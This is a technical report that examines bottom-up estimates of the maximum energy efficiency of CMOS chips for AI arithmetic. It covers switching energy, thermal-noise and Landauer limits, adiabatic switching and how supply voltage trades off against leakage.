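# Bottom-up estimates of the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS chips for AI arithmetic

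## What the estimates measure and which chips they cover

Almost all digital chips, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models, use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology. Paired transistors pull each signal up to the supply voltage or down to zero, and each time a signal changes, some electrical energy turns into heat. A chip's energy efficiency is the number of arithmetic operations it completes per joule. According to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that.

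The cost and scale of AI depend partly on how much further chip efficiency can rise. As of 2025, the power needed to train the largest models was doubling every year, while the efficiency of AI hardware was improving by roughly 40% a year, according to *AI energy use*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. If efficiency stops rising, the price of electricity sets a lower limit on the price of computation, however cheap the chips become.

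Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of digital CMOS chips from the physics of transistors and wires. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) in either direction. That central value is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, at the same precision.

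### Operations, number formats and joules

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which are made up of multiply-accumulates. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* counts this as two operations. The energy per multiply-accumulate is therefore twice the energy per FLOP, and confusing the two shifts a comparison by a factor of two.

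Floating-point formats store numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest hold the mantissa, its significant digits. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. The H100 has two FP8 formats, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits and the other with 5 and 2 (NVIDIA, 2022). An FP4 number can take at most 16 values. Operations are named after the format of their inputs only. A GPU's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, can multiply FP16 inputs and add up the products in FP32, so an "FP16 operation" may well be an addition of 32-bit numbers.

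Efficiency in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) is the same quantity as FLOP per second per watt, since a watt is a joule per second. Its inverse is the energy per operation. This report gives such energies in picojoules (pJ, 10^-12 joules), femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules) and attojoules (aJ, 10^-18 joules).

| | Efficiency | Energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J | 0.7 pJ |
| Round number for reference | 10^15 FLOP/J | 1 fJ |
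| Central ceiling of Ho and colleagues, FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J | 0.21 fJ |
| The same ceiling, converted to FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J | 3.4 fJ |

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second and up to 700 watts, but that rate relies on sparsity, a feature that doubles throughput when a network's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. The rate for ordinary, dense matrices is half that, about 990 trillion operations per second. Dividing by 700 watts gives an efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

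This is also a peak rate, which a chip reaches only if data arrive as fast as the arithmetic units can process them. In one example in NVIDIA's guide, a network layer that handles 512 inputs at once does 315 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, and its speed is limited by the arithmetic. With a single input, the same layer does one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Semiconductor Engineering's *Looking Beyond TOPS/W* notes that manufacturers also differ on whether their efficiency figures include the memory's power.

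*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy per operation of GPU-class systems at 10 to 100 pJ, at least 14 times that of the H100 at peak throughput. This range includes cooling and power conversion, which explain a factor of 1.5 at most. The rest of the difference presumably comes from number formats, older chips and the energy used to move data. Figures are comparable only if they are for the same precision and include the same parts of the system.

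### What a gate loses when it switches

The simplest CMOS gate is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It has a PMOS transistor, which connects the output to the supply voltage V, and an NMOS transistor, which connects the output to ground. The output wire and the gate inputs it feeds act as a capacitor with capacitance C, which must charge before the next gate receives a 1.

Ng, Yeap and colleagues, in *Power Consumption in CMOS Circuits*, follow the energy through one cycle:

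1. The input falls from 1 to 0. The PMOS transistor turns on, the NMOS transistor turns off, and current flows from the supply until the output reaches V. The supply has now delivered a charge CV at voltage V, which is an energy of CV². The capacitor holds half of it, ½CV². The other half has become heat in the PMOS transistor.
2. The input rises back to 1. The transistors swap roles, and the stored ½CV² drains to ground through the NMOS transistor, also as heat.

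The full cycle therefore dissipates CV² of energy. If the supply voltage stays constant during charging, transistors with lower resistance charge the output faster but dissipate the same energy. Halving V cuts the loss to a quarter.

In their web summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues use CV² as the energy for each wire that an operation charges, reasoning that the wire must both charge and discharge. A wire that changes state only once during an operation loses ½CV², so this overestimates its loss by a factor of two, which is small compared with the error bars.

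Mamaluy and colleagues simulated a state-of-the-art transistor and found a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10^-18 farads). At 0.7 volts, CV² is 31 attojoules (aJ). They give a range of 30 to 50 aJ, and the upper end allows for stray capacitance around the device.

### Dynamic and static losses

Dynamic dissipation is the energy used to change signals. It has three parts: switching the transistors, charging the wires between them, and short-circuit current. Short-circuit current flows because an input takes time to rise or fall, during which both transistors in a CMOS pair briefly conduct and current runs straight from the supply to ground.

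Static dissipation continues even when no transistors are switching. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current between its terminals, and in very small devices electrons also tunnel through the thin insulating layer under the gate. The power lost is the supply voltage times the total leakage current.

Ho and colleagues add a fifth category, the energy used to store information, and give rough present-day energy figures for each category. They stress that the figures vary with hardware and task.

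| Loss | Present-day example | Place in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | Switching one CMOS gate: 100 aJ to 100 fJ | Included |
| Wires | Sending a bit across a chip: 600 fJ; reading a bit from DRAM: about 5 pJ | Included, but mainly as the short wires of the arithmetic unit |
| Short-circuit current | One inverter: 20 fJ | Dropped at the start |
| Leakage | One transistor over 100 picoseconds: about 1 aJ | Examined, then left out |
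| Storage | Holding a bit in DRAM: 10 fJ | Dropped at the start |

DRAM is the main memory of a computer, usually on chips separate from the processor.

There is good reason to leave out short-circuit current. It accounts for 20 fJ in the table, compared with about 100 fJ for charging and discharging the same inverter, and Ho and colleagues estimate that including it would change the result by a factor of 1.5 at most. A lecture by Pan (2008), in *Design for Low Power*, gives a lower figure, under 10% of dynamic power when a gate's input and output change at similar speeds.

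The case for leaving out storage is less clear. Ho and colleagues omit it because it is much smaller than the other losses. Storing one bit now takes 10 fJ, which is small compared with the 5 pJ of a DRAM access but equals the energy of almost 50 operations at the ceiling of 0.21 fJ per operation. The omission does no harm if each stored bit is used in many more than 50 operations, or if the energy needed for storage falls along with that for arithmetic.

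Ho and colleagues' final model has no leakage term because newer transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel (FinFETs) leak far less than older flat ones. The loss per transistor is tiny, but every transistor on the chip leaks all the time. Their worked example uses 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a value from the literature on flat transistors. For the H100's 80 billion transistors at 0.65 volts, this gives 520 watts, about as much as the whole chip uses.

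Each of these omissions raises the estimate of maximum efficiency, because leaving out a loss understates the energy an operation uses.

### Calculating from the bottom up

A bottom-up estimate starts from single physical events. It multiplies the energy of one event by the number of such events in an operation, does this for each kind of component, and adds the results. The model of Ho and colleagues has two terms:

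energy per FLOP = (energy per transistor switch × switches per FLOP) + (capacitance per metre of wire × length of a wire × wires charged per FLOP × V²)

The ceiling is the inverse of the lowest energy that this sum can reach.

Present-day numbers show how the method works. Mamaluy and colleagues put the logic energy of a digital multiply-accumulate at 0.1 to 5 pJ. At 40 aJ per switch, the lower figure corresponds to 2,500 switching events, ignoring wires. This count is plausible, since a single integer operation of modest precision takes 100 to 10,000 gates according to *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (2026). An estimator also needs the activity factor, which is the share of gates that switch in each clock cycle. Pan gives 0.1 as typical for logic.

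Forecasters more commonly predict efficiency by extending a trend line. For example, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that efficiency has doubled about every two years, a trend that can be extended to any future year. A trend line includes every improvement engineers made, even those nobody thought to model, but it doesn't show where improvement must stop. A bottom-up estimate does give a limit, but its factors multiply, so a tenfold error in the number of switches causes a tenfold error in the transistor term. An estimator can also overlook a kind of loss altogether.

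For this reason Ho and colleagues give a range for every factor. They complain that earlier forecasts did not, including those in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the long-range forecast of chip technology from the engineering association IEEE. Without a range, it is hard to tell whether later chips have proved a forecast wrong.

### Four bits and 300 kelvin

The energy of an operation depends heavily on its precision. A circuit that multiplies two numbers by the schoolbook method multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, which takes 16 one-bit products for 4-bit numbers and 256 for 16-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues assume that energy is also proportional to the square of the number of bits. They choose 4-bit operations because they want an optimistic upper bound that is still useful in practice, and because neural networks tolerate low precision.

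The evidence that 4 bits are enough for training is much stronger now than in 2023, when it consisted mainly of proposals. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a language model with billions of parameters on several trillion tokens (pieces of text) in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, with accuracy comparable to FP8. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares training recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. It still judges recipes by how close they come to 16-bit training, so 4-bit training is practical but does not yet fully match 16-bit.

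Ho and colleagues also use the square rule to compare their ceiling with the H100, because NVIDIA's specifications list no 4-bit mode for that chip. They divide the ceiling by 16 to get an FP16 value, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Real chips do not follow the rule closely. On the H100, going from FP16 to FP8 doubles the throughput, whereas the rule predicts a factor of four. The same comparison at FP8 therefore gives a factor of about 400, so the 207 figure applies only to 16-bit arithmetic.

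Temperature matters much less. The lowest usable switching energy is a multiple of kT, the typical energy of thermal motion, which is proportional to absolute temperature. Ho and colleagues use 300 kelvin (27°C) to represent a range from 0 to 100°C. At 100°C, kT is only 24% higher, which is negligible in an estimate meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

### The chips that the ceiling applies to

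A ceiling for "CMOS" needs a definition of CMOS, or any new invention could count as an exception. Ho and colleagues set five criteria, which roughly follow the line that the IRDS draws between continued scaling of present technology ("More Moore") and its possible successors ("Beyond CMOS"):

- Logic is digital. This excludes analog circuits, which compute with continuous voltages or currents.
- Electric charge carries the state of the computation. This excludes magnetic spin and optical connections.
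- Operations are mostly irreversible: the charge on a switched node drains away as heat. This excludes adiabatic switching, which charges and discharges circuits slowly enough to recover most of the energy.
- Memory is separate from logic, with a connection between them. This excludes devices that compute inside the memory itself.
- The chip contains no engineered nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotube wires.

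FinFETs count as CMOS under this definition, although the strictest use of the term covers only flat transistors. The last criterion is the least precise. Ho and colleagues use a standard definition of a nanomaterial as anything with a dimension or internal structure between 1 and 100 nanometres, which, taken literally, would include the silicon fins of a FinFET. The criterion makes more sense if it is read as excluding new materials.

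Ho and colleagues identify irreversibility as the most important assumption. The CV² loss comes from charging from a fixed supply and draining to ground, so a circuit that recovered the charge could exceed the estimated maximum efficiency without contradicting the calculation, as could an analog chip.

Researchers disagree about whether large gains require leaving digital CMOS. Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 fJ per operation and argue that a better digital switch alone cannot reach it, because even the most efficient 8-bit multiply-accumulate uses 0.1 pJ, the top of that range. Under the square rule, the central value of Ho and colleagues implies about 1.7 fJ for the same operation, which is some 60 times less and well within the target. Most of the disagreement is about the energy of a single switching event. Mamaluy and colleagues assume a switch that uses 30 to 50 aJ,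 whereas Ho and colleagues allow that figure to fall to between 0.03 and 1 aJ.

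## The least energy one transistor switch can use

Ho and colleagues start their estimate of switching energy from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. They raise it by one to two orders of magnitude because a bit must also survive thermal noise. After comparing the result with earlier papers, they settle on a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or 0.03 to 1 aJ. This is 7 to 240 kT, where kT is 0.0041 aJ at 300 kelvin.

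### The Landauer limit

A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, of IBM, pointed out that this lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the logarithm. The slip does not affect their final range.)

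The Landauer limit applies to losing information, not to switching itself. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the inputs are random and the circuit does not keep them, two bits of information become 0.81 bits, and the gate must release at least 0.82 kT. An inverter loses no information, because its output reveals its input, so the limit sets no minimum energy for it. A CMOS inverter still dissipates CV² in every cycle, which is about 11,000 times kT ln 2 for the transistor that Mamaluy and colleagues simulated.

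### Thermal noise and error rates

Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni (2014), in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, describe a switch as a particle that sits in one of two positions with an energy barrier between them. Thermal motion occasionally gives the particle enough energy to jump the barrier, which flips the bit. The probability that its thermal energy exceeds a barrier of height E is

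p = exp(−E/kT), which gives E = kT ln(1/p)

A barrier of kT ln 2 gives p = 0.5. At the Landauer limit, then, the bit is no better than a coin toss.

How much more energy a chip needs depends on how many errors its users accept. Suppose they accept one thermal error a year from a chip the size of the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 GHz. If 10% of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, there are 1.5 × 10^19 switching events per second, or 4.6 × 10^26 per year. The natural logarithm of 4.6 × 10^26 is 61, so each switching event needs about 61 kT, or 0.25 aJ.

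| Energy per switch | Error probability | Thermal errors on this chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 kT (Landauer limit) | 1 in 2 | 7 × 10^18 per second |
| 7 kT (0.03 aJ) | 1 in 1,400 | 10^16 per second |
| 39 kT (0.16 aJ) | 1.6 × 10^-17 | about 230 per second |
| 61 kT (0.25 aJ) | 2 × 10^-27 | 1 per year |
| 92 kT (0.38 aJ) | 10^-40 | 1 in 20 trillion years |
| 240 kT (1 aJ) | about 10^-105 | effectively none |

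Stricter reliability requirements add little to the energy per switch, because it grows only with the logarithm of the reliability. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 73 kT per switch to make one error a year in total. In *Error-Corrected Computing*, DeBenedictis and Zima (2015) get 71 kT for a supercomputer that does 10^18 operations per second for three years, with 100,000 gate operations per operation. In the slides for the 2016 paper, DeBenedictis and colleagues put the lowest energy for ordinary reliability at 30 to 100 kT.

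The formula is less well established than the Landauer limit. Frank (2017), in *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited*, calls it "informal conventional wisdom" that nobody has proved in general. The answer also depends somewhat on how the noise is modeled. DeBenedictis and Zima also quote a formula from Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon, who treat the noise as a random voltage with a bell-shaped distribution, which gives an error probability of about 10^-15 at 64 kT. By this formula, limiting the chip above to one error a year would take about 116 kT, or 0.48 aJ, roughly twice what the first formula gives.

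Cooling the chip lowers kT but doesn't save energy overall, as Frank (2005) explains in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, because the entropy each operation releases doesn't depend on the chip's temperature and must eventually pass into surroundings at about 300 kelvin. For example, a recent superconducting memory bit flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy, but it works at −269°C. The refrigeration considerably reduces its advantage over today's chips, according to Amir (2026) in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*.

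### The papers behind the range

Ho and colleagues cite three papers and read their estimates as ranging from about 0.03 to 0.6 aJ per switch. Two of them, Frank's 2005 paper and the chapter by Zhirnov and colleagues, support that range less than the citations suggest.

Frank doubts that the energy per bit will ever fall much below 1 electronvolt, which is 39 kT or 0.16 aJ. This is close to 0.17 aJ, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. But a logic signal in 2005 consisted of about 10,000 electrons, and each needs a barrier of about 1 electronvolt to keep it from leaking away. Frank doubts that ordinary transistors can work with many fewer than 100 electrons, which puts the minimum signal at about 100 electronvolts, or 16 aJ. That is 16 times the top of the range that Ho and colleagues adopt.

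The requirement is probably too strict for a CMOS gate, because the supply keeps replacing electrons that leak from the output. Leakage therefore wastes power without immediately flipping the bit. The requirement still shows that the range depends on large assumptions, since 0.17 aJ at 0.2 volts is the energy of only about five electrons.

Zhirnov and colleagues divide a switching operation into three steps: lowering the barrier, moving the electrons across and raising the barrier again. Lowering or raising the barrier takes energy about equal to the barrier height, and so does moving each electron. With a single electron and a barrier near kT ln 2, they get a minimum of roughly 3 kT, or 0.01 aJ. A gate that sends one electron to each of four other gates needs about 6 kT. Both figures assume a barrier so low that half of all bits are wrong, so they cannot describe working logic. With a barrier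 of 61 kT, the same method gives 183 kT (0.76 aJ) for one electron and 366 kT (1.5 aJ) for a gate that drives four others.

The 0.6 aJ figure in their chapter matches the highest estimate that Ho and colleagues report, but it is for a memory cell that must hold an electron for ten years, not for a logic switch. *Implications of Scales in Processing of Information* better supports the upper end, putting the minimum energy for any change of a binary state above 250 kT, or about 1 aJ.

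The lower end of the range is too low for ordinary digital logic. At 7 kT, one switch in 1,400 goes wrong. Ho and colleagues assume 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, so one operation in 47 would contain an error with 30 switches, and about one in five with 300. A neural network might tolerate some wrong digits, but a flipped bit can also corrupt an exponent, a memory address or an instruction.

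### Trading energy against errors

A chip could run at lower energy if it corrected its own errors. The third paper, *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory* (Agarwal, Cook and colleagues, 2016), looks for the balance between running at lower energy and correcting more errors that minimizes energy per operation. It reports new error-correction methods whose energy limit is about half that of existing approaches. DeBenedictis, a co-author, had described a similar calculation with Zima a year earlier.

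Duplication, the most obvious method, saves no energy. Suppose two copies of a circuit each run at half the original energy E, and a comparator checks that they agree. An error goes unnoticed only if both copies fail in the same way, which has a probability of about exp(−E/2kT) squared, or exp(−E/kT). One circuit at full energy has the same error probability and needs no comparator. Frank's 2005 paper claims more generally that an encoded bit needs at least as much total energy as a single bit of equal reliability.

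DeBenedictis and Zima get around this by representing an integer as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, such as 199, 233, 194 and 239. These four remainders identify any integer up to about 2 billion, and a circuit can add or multiply each remainder separately. Two extra remainders make errors detectable. If one or two of the six are wrong, the six are no longer consistent with each other, so an error can pass unnoticed only if at least three are wrong at once. Each gate can then run at about a third of the energy, 24 to 28 kT instead of 71. Six remainders need 50% more circuitry than four, so the net saving is about a factor of two.

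This estimate leaves out some overhead. The scheme needs six copies of the control logic, and the checking circuits must use very little energy to preserve the saving. The remainders are 8 or 9 bits long, so it is unclear how much the scheme would help with 4-bit numbers.

If error correction saves a factor of two, the minimum is about 36 kT, or 0.15 aJ, which is five times the lower end of Ho and colleagues' range. Replacing their lower end with this value would raise the midpoint from 0.17 to 0.39 aJ, a factor of 2.2. That increase is small compared with the gap between any of these figures and the energy of a complete logic gate.

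### What a practical logic node uses

A transistor on a chip has to drive other transistors, so the relevant unit is the logic node, which is a gate's output together with the wires and gate inputs it must charge. The talk *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) bases its estimate on the 2022 edition of the IRDS, the industry roadmap, instead of on kT. In this estimate, typical signal energy bottoms out at about 0.2 fJ (200 aJ, or 48,000 kT) around 2030. That is almost exactly what the central estimate of Ho and colleagues allows for an entire four-bit operation.

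Most of this energy does not go into the transistors' channels, the strips of silicon that carry the current. A complete node uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as the channels in its gate, for four reasons:

- Cell parasitics are unwanted capacitances inside the gate, for example between a transistor's control electrode and the metal contacts beside it. They charge and discharge with every signal.
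- Wire parasitics are the capacitances of the wires that lead to the next gates.
- Fan-out is the number of gate inputs that one output drives. Frank and Edwards use three, and Zhirnov and colleagues give four as typical for microprocessors.
- Sizing refers to the use of wider transistors, which deliver more current and charge the node faster but have more capacitance themselves. In the 2017 talk, Frank says that real gates are often about 20 times the minimum width.

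Dividing 0.2 fJ by the overhead factor of 35 leaves 5.7 aJ for all the channels in the gate. An inverter has two transistors, and a modern transistor has one to four channels. With three channels per transistor, each channel uses just under 1 aJ, or 230 kT. Frank and Edwards estimate that energy could fall by roughly another factor of four before thermal noise becomes a problem. That would bring each channel down to 58 kT, close to the 61 kT in the earlier example, but with the overhead the complete node would use about 50 aJ.

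The disagreement is therefore about what the noise limit applies to. Frank and Edwards apply it to one channel and assume everything around the channel keeps its present proportions. Ho and colleagues apply it to the whole transistor and add the energy of one short wire, which they calculate separately. The roadmap figure already includes wires, so adding a wire term would count them twice.

Designers could reduce the overhead below 30 to 40 by using narrower transistors, shorter wires and lower fan-out, if they accepted slower circuits. But the forecast has changed little since 2017, when Frank used the roadmap that preceded the IRDS and expected node energy to level off at about 1,000 electronvolts, or 0.16 fJ. The roadmap figure is the better guide for a chip that engineers could build by known methods. The noise limit bounds what they might achieve if they removed nearly all the overhead.

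Frank and Edwards estimate that switching energy will fall by only about a factor of two on the roadmap between 2022 and 2037, and that it could fall by about a factor of eight before thermal noise interferes. If supply voltages can fall well below their planned values, the gain by the end of the roadmap could be as much as a factor of 12. Either way, progress would be much slower than before. By their figures, the energy of a minimum-sized gate fell from about 1 fJ in 1997 to 5 aJ in 2022, a factor of 200 in 25 years, which means it halved every three years or slightly more.

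In June 2026 IBM presented a manufacturing process that it classes as below 1 nanometre and that stacks transistors on top of one another. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre process from 2021 and could reach the market within about five years. If the efficiency gain means 1.7 times as much computation per joule, it is in line with the roadmap's factor of two.

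### Adiabatic switching

Thermal noise determines how much energy a signal must have, but the circuit does not have to turn that energy into heat. Adiabatic switching recovers most of it, whereas all the estimates so far assume that it becomes heat.

A conventional gate applies the full supply voltage to the uncharged wire all at once. In an adiabatic circuit, the supply voltage starts at the wire's voltage and rises gradually, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. Frank gives the loss as Q²R/t, where Q is the charge, R the resistance and t the duration of the ramp. Since Q = CV, this equals CV² × (RC/t). A ramp that lasts 100 times as long as RC, the circuit's natural charging time, loses 1% of CV², compared with 50% for sudden charging. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back to the supply, where a resonator (an oscillating circuit) can store the energy for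 the next cycle.

The Landauer limit still applies to any information the circuit erases. A circuit can go below the limit only if its logic is reversible, meaning that each operation's inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs. Such a circuit clears intermediate results by reversing the steps that produced them.

Frank and Edwards modelled the possible gain with transistor data from the roadmap:

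| Type of switching | Supply voltage | Energy lost per node switch |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 2022 | Roadmap value | 490 aJ |
| Conventional, 2037 | Roadmap value | 240 aJ |
| Conventional | 0.245 volts | 40 aJ |
| Adiabatic | 0.245 volts | 0.1 aJ |

Adiabatic switching uses about 400 times less energy than conventional switching at the same low voltage, and about 100 times less than conventional switching at its optimal voltage. The adiabatic loss of 0.1 aJ is about 24 kT, which is below the noise limit for a circuit that discards its signals.

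These results are for very slow operation, with each die (the piece of silicon that makes up a chip) using 0.01 watts. At 0.1 aJ per switch, that allows 10^17 switches per second. A conventional 700-watt chip with the roadmap's 2037 transistors would make 2.9 × 10^18, so replacing it would take about 30 adiabatic dies. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley of Vaire Computing, a British startup, as saying that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. By Frank's formula, power falls by a factor of four, but the energy per operation falls only by half because each operation takes twice as long. Two half-speed chips can therefore do the work of one full-speed chip with half the electricity, but with the added expense of buying a second chip.

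Slower switching saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak for longer during each operation. In Frank and Edwards's model, efficiency peaks when leakage accounts for half the power. The model omits the current that leaks through the insulation under the gate and the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs. It is also uncertain whether the circuit would work at 0.245 volts, where a channel has only 27 kT of energy. The simple noise formula gives an error probability of about 1 in 500 billion per switch at that energy. Synchronising the voltage ramps across the whole chip requires many additional power and clock lines, which also lose energy.

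Hardware has so far saved much less energy in logic. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator on the same chip. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Frank calls it the first physical chip to do so. The chip was made in a 22-nanometre process and runs at 500 MHz. It reached an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. If the factor is the ratio of conventional to actual energy use, the savings are 44% and 29%. The 29% matches the saving of around 30% in Science News' *Low power, high tech*, and the 44% is close to the halving of electricity use that Vaire described to Kahn (2025).

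Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The company planned to focus on logic in its second chip and to aim for competitive speed and size as well as energy recovery. Memory may be an easier place to start because its regular rows and columns need less extra circuitry. Agarwal and colleagues report testing an adiabatic memory that was about 85 times as energy-efficient as standard designs.

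## How far the supply voltage can fall before leakage takes over

A conventional circuit loses energy CV² in every cycle, so its energy use depends more strongly on the supply voltage V than on anything else engineers can adjust. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the voltage affects the energy needed to charge wires, which varies by a factor of 36 across their range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Leakage is the main limit on how close they could come to 0.1 volts, but the final model omits it.

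### Why supply voltages stopped falling

According to *Beyond the Silicon Plateau*, most digital chips ran at 5 volts for nearly two decades starting in the 1980s, largely because they had to work with older circuits made of bipolar transistors. Supply voltages fell below 1 volt after transistor channels shrank below 90 nanometres in the 2000s. Going from 5 volts to 1 volt cuts switching energy by a factor of 25.

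Engineers had planned for lower supply voltages since 1974, when Robert Dennard showed the effects of shrinking voltages in proportion to a transistor's dimensions. Transistors scaled this way become faster and cheaper while the power per unit area stays constant, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*.

Chipmakers could not keep lowering the supply voltage because of the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. A chip is fast only if its supply voltage is well above the threshold, so the two had to fall together. But a transistor below its threshold still conducts a little, because some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier in the channel. The subthreshold swing is the change in gate voltage that changes this current tenfold. It cannot be less than (kT/q) × ln 10, where q is the charge of an electron.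 At room temperature kT/q, the thermal voltage, is 26 millivolts, so the swing is at least 60 millivolts.

The thermal voltage does not shrink with the transistor. In an ideal transistor, every 60-millivolt cut in the threshold voltage multiplies leakage by ten. *Energy efficiency limits of digital circuits based on CMOS transistors* (Alon, King Liu and Kuhn, 2015) gives this as the reason Dennard scaling ended in the early 2000s.

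Mamaluy and colleagues write that CV² now falls from one chip generation to the next only because the gate capacitance falls. *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, however, reports that even capacitance has improved little over the past decade because of stray capacitance. The IRDS projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, which would reduce CV² by only 27%.

### The lowest voltage at which a gate works

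In 1972 the engineers R. M. Swanson and J. D. Meindl calculated the lowest supply voltage at which a CMOS inverter still works. Voltages on a real chip drift away from their ideal values, and each gate has to push them back. An inverter does this only if a small change at its input causes a larger change at its output. For two matched transistors below threshold, the ratio of output change to input change is at most

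gain = (e^(V/2V_T) − 1) / n

Here V_T is the thermal voltage and n is the subthreshold swing S divided by its ideal value, V_T × ln 10. Setting the gain to 1 gives the minimum voltage:

V_min = 2V_T × ln(1 + S/(V_T × ln 10))

With an ideal swing of 60 millivolts, V_min is 36 millivolts. *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling* (Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, 2004) uses a swing of 90 millivolts, which was more typical of the technology of the time, and gets a V_min of 48 millivolts. A simulated chain of inverters worked at that voltage, although its signals shrank to less than 30 millivolts.

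Ho and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, which gives 104 millivolts instead of the 36 they quote beside it. Zhai and colleagues include the logarithm, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint. The misprint doesn't affect the ceiling, because Ho and colleagues chose their 0.1-volt minimum for other reasons. They point out that at 36 millivolts a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and they expect the error correction needed at such a voltage to cancel the energy savings.

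### The voltage that uses the least energy

Lowering the supply voltage starts to waste energy while the voltage is still well above 36 millivolts. A lower voltage makes each gate slower, so every operation takes longer, and all the transistors leak throughout.

King Liu (2016), in *Device Challenges and Opportunities*, presents a simple model of this trade-off, taken from the 2015 chapter. In the model, a signal passes through a chain of L gates in each clock cycle, where L is the logic depth, and each gate has a fan-out of f. If α is the activity factor, the energy per cycle is

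E = αLfCV² + Lf × I_off × V × t

The first term is switching and the second is leakage, where I_off is the current through a transistor that is off. The cycle time t is LfCV/(2I_on), where I_on is the current through a transistor that is on. Substituting it gives

E = αLfCV² × [1 + (Lf/2α) / (I_on/I_off)]

Leakage energy depends on the ratio of a transistor's on-current to its off-current. Below threshold, this ratio is 10^(V/S), where V is the supply voltage and S is the subthreshold swing. *Atomic threshold-switching enabled MoS2 transistors towards ultralow-power electronics* uses the same form. As the voltage falls, the switching energy shrinks slowly, as V², but the leakage energy grows exponentially, so the total energy per operation has a minimum.

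King Liu gives typical values of 15 to 40 for logic depth, 3 to 8 for fan-out and 0.1% to 10% for activity. The table uses a depth of 25, a fan-out of 4 and an ideal swing of 60 millivolts.

| Supply voltage | Leakage as a multiple of switching energy, 1% activity | Total energy relative to 0.7 V, 1% activity | Total energy relative to 0.7 V, 10% activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | negligible | 100% | 100% |
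| 0.5 V | negligible | 51% | 51% |
| 0.3 V | 0.05 | 19% | 18% |
| 0.26 V | 0.23 | 17% (minimum) | 14% |
| 0.19 V | 3.4 | 32% | 10% (minimum) |
| 0.1 V | 108 | 222% | 24% |

At 1% activity, a circuit uses 13 times as much energy at 0.1 volts as at 0.26 volts, and more than twice as much as at 0.7 volts. A busier circuit can run efficiently at lower voltages because it does more useful switching for the same leakage. Even so, lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts can cut energy use by at most a factor of 6 at 1% activity and 10 at 10% activity.

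These figures are optimistic because they assume an ideal swing at room temperature. With a swing of 90 millivolts, the best voltages rise to 0.39 and 0.28 volts. Heat also matters more here than for thermal noise. At 100°C the ideal swing is 74 millivolts, which raises the best voltage by 24% and the minimum energy by 55%.

### The case for ignoring leakage

Ho and colleagues' 520-watt leakage figure applies to older, flat transistors. They repeat the calculation for FinFETs, using a published figure of about 0.2 picoamperes per transistor, and get 0.01 watts. With the lowest leakage they consider achievable and a supply of 0.1 volts, the total is 4 to 24 microwatts.

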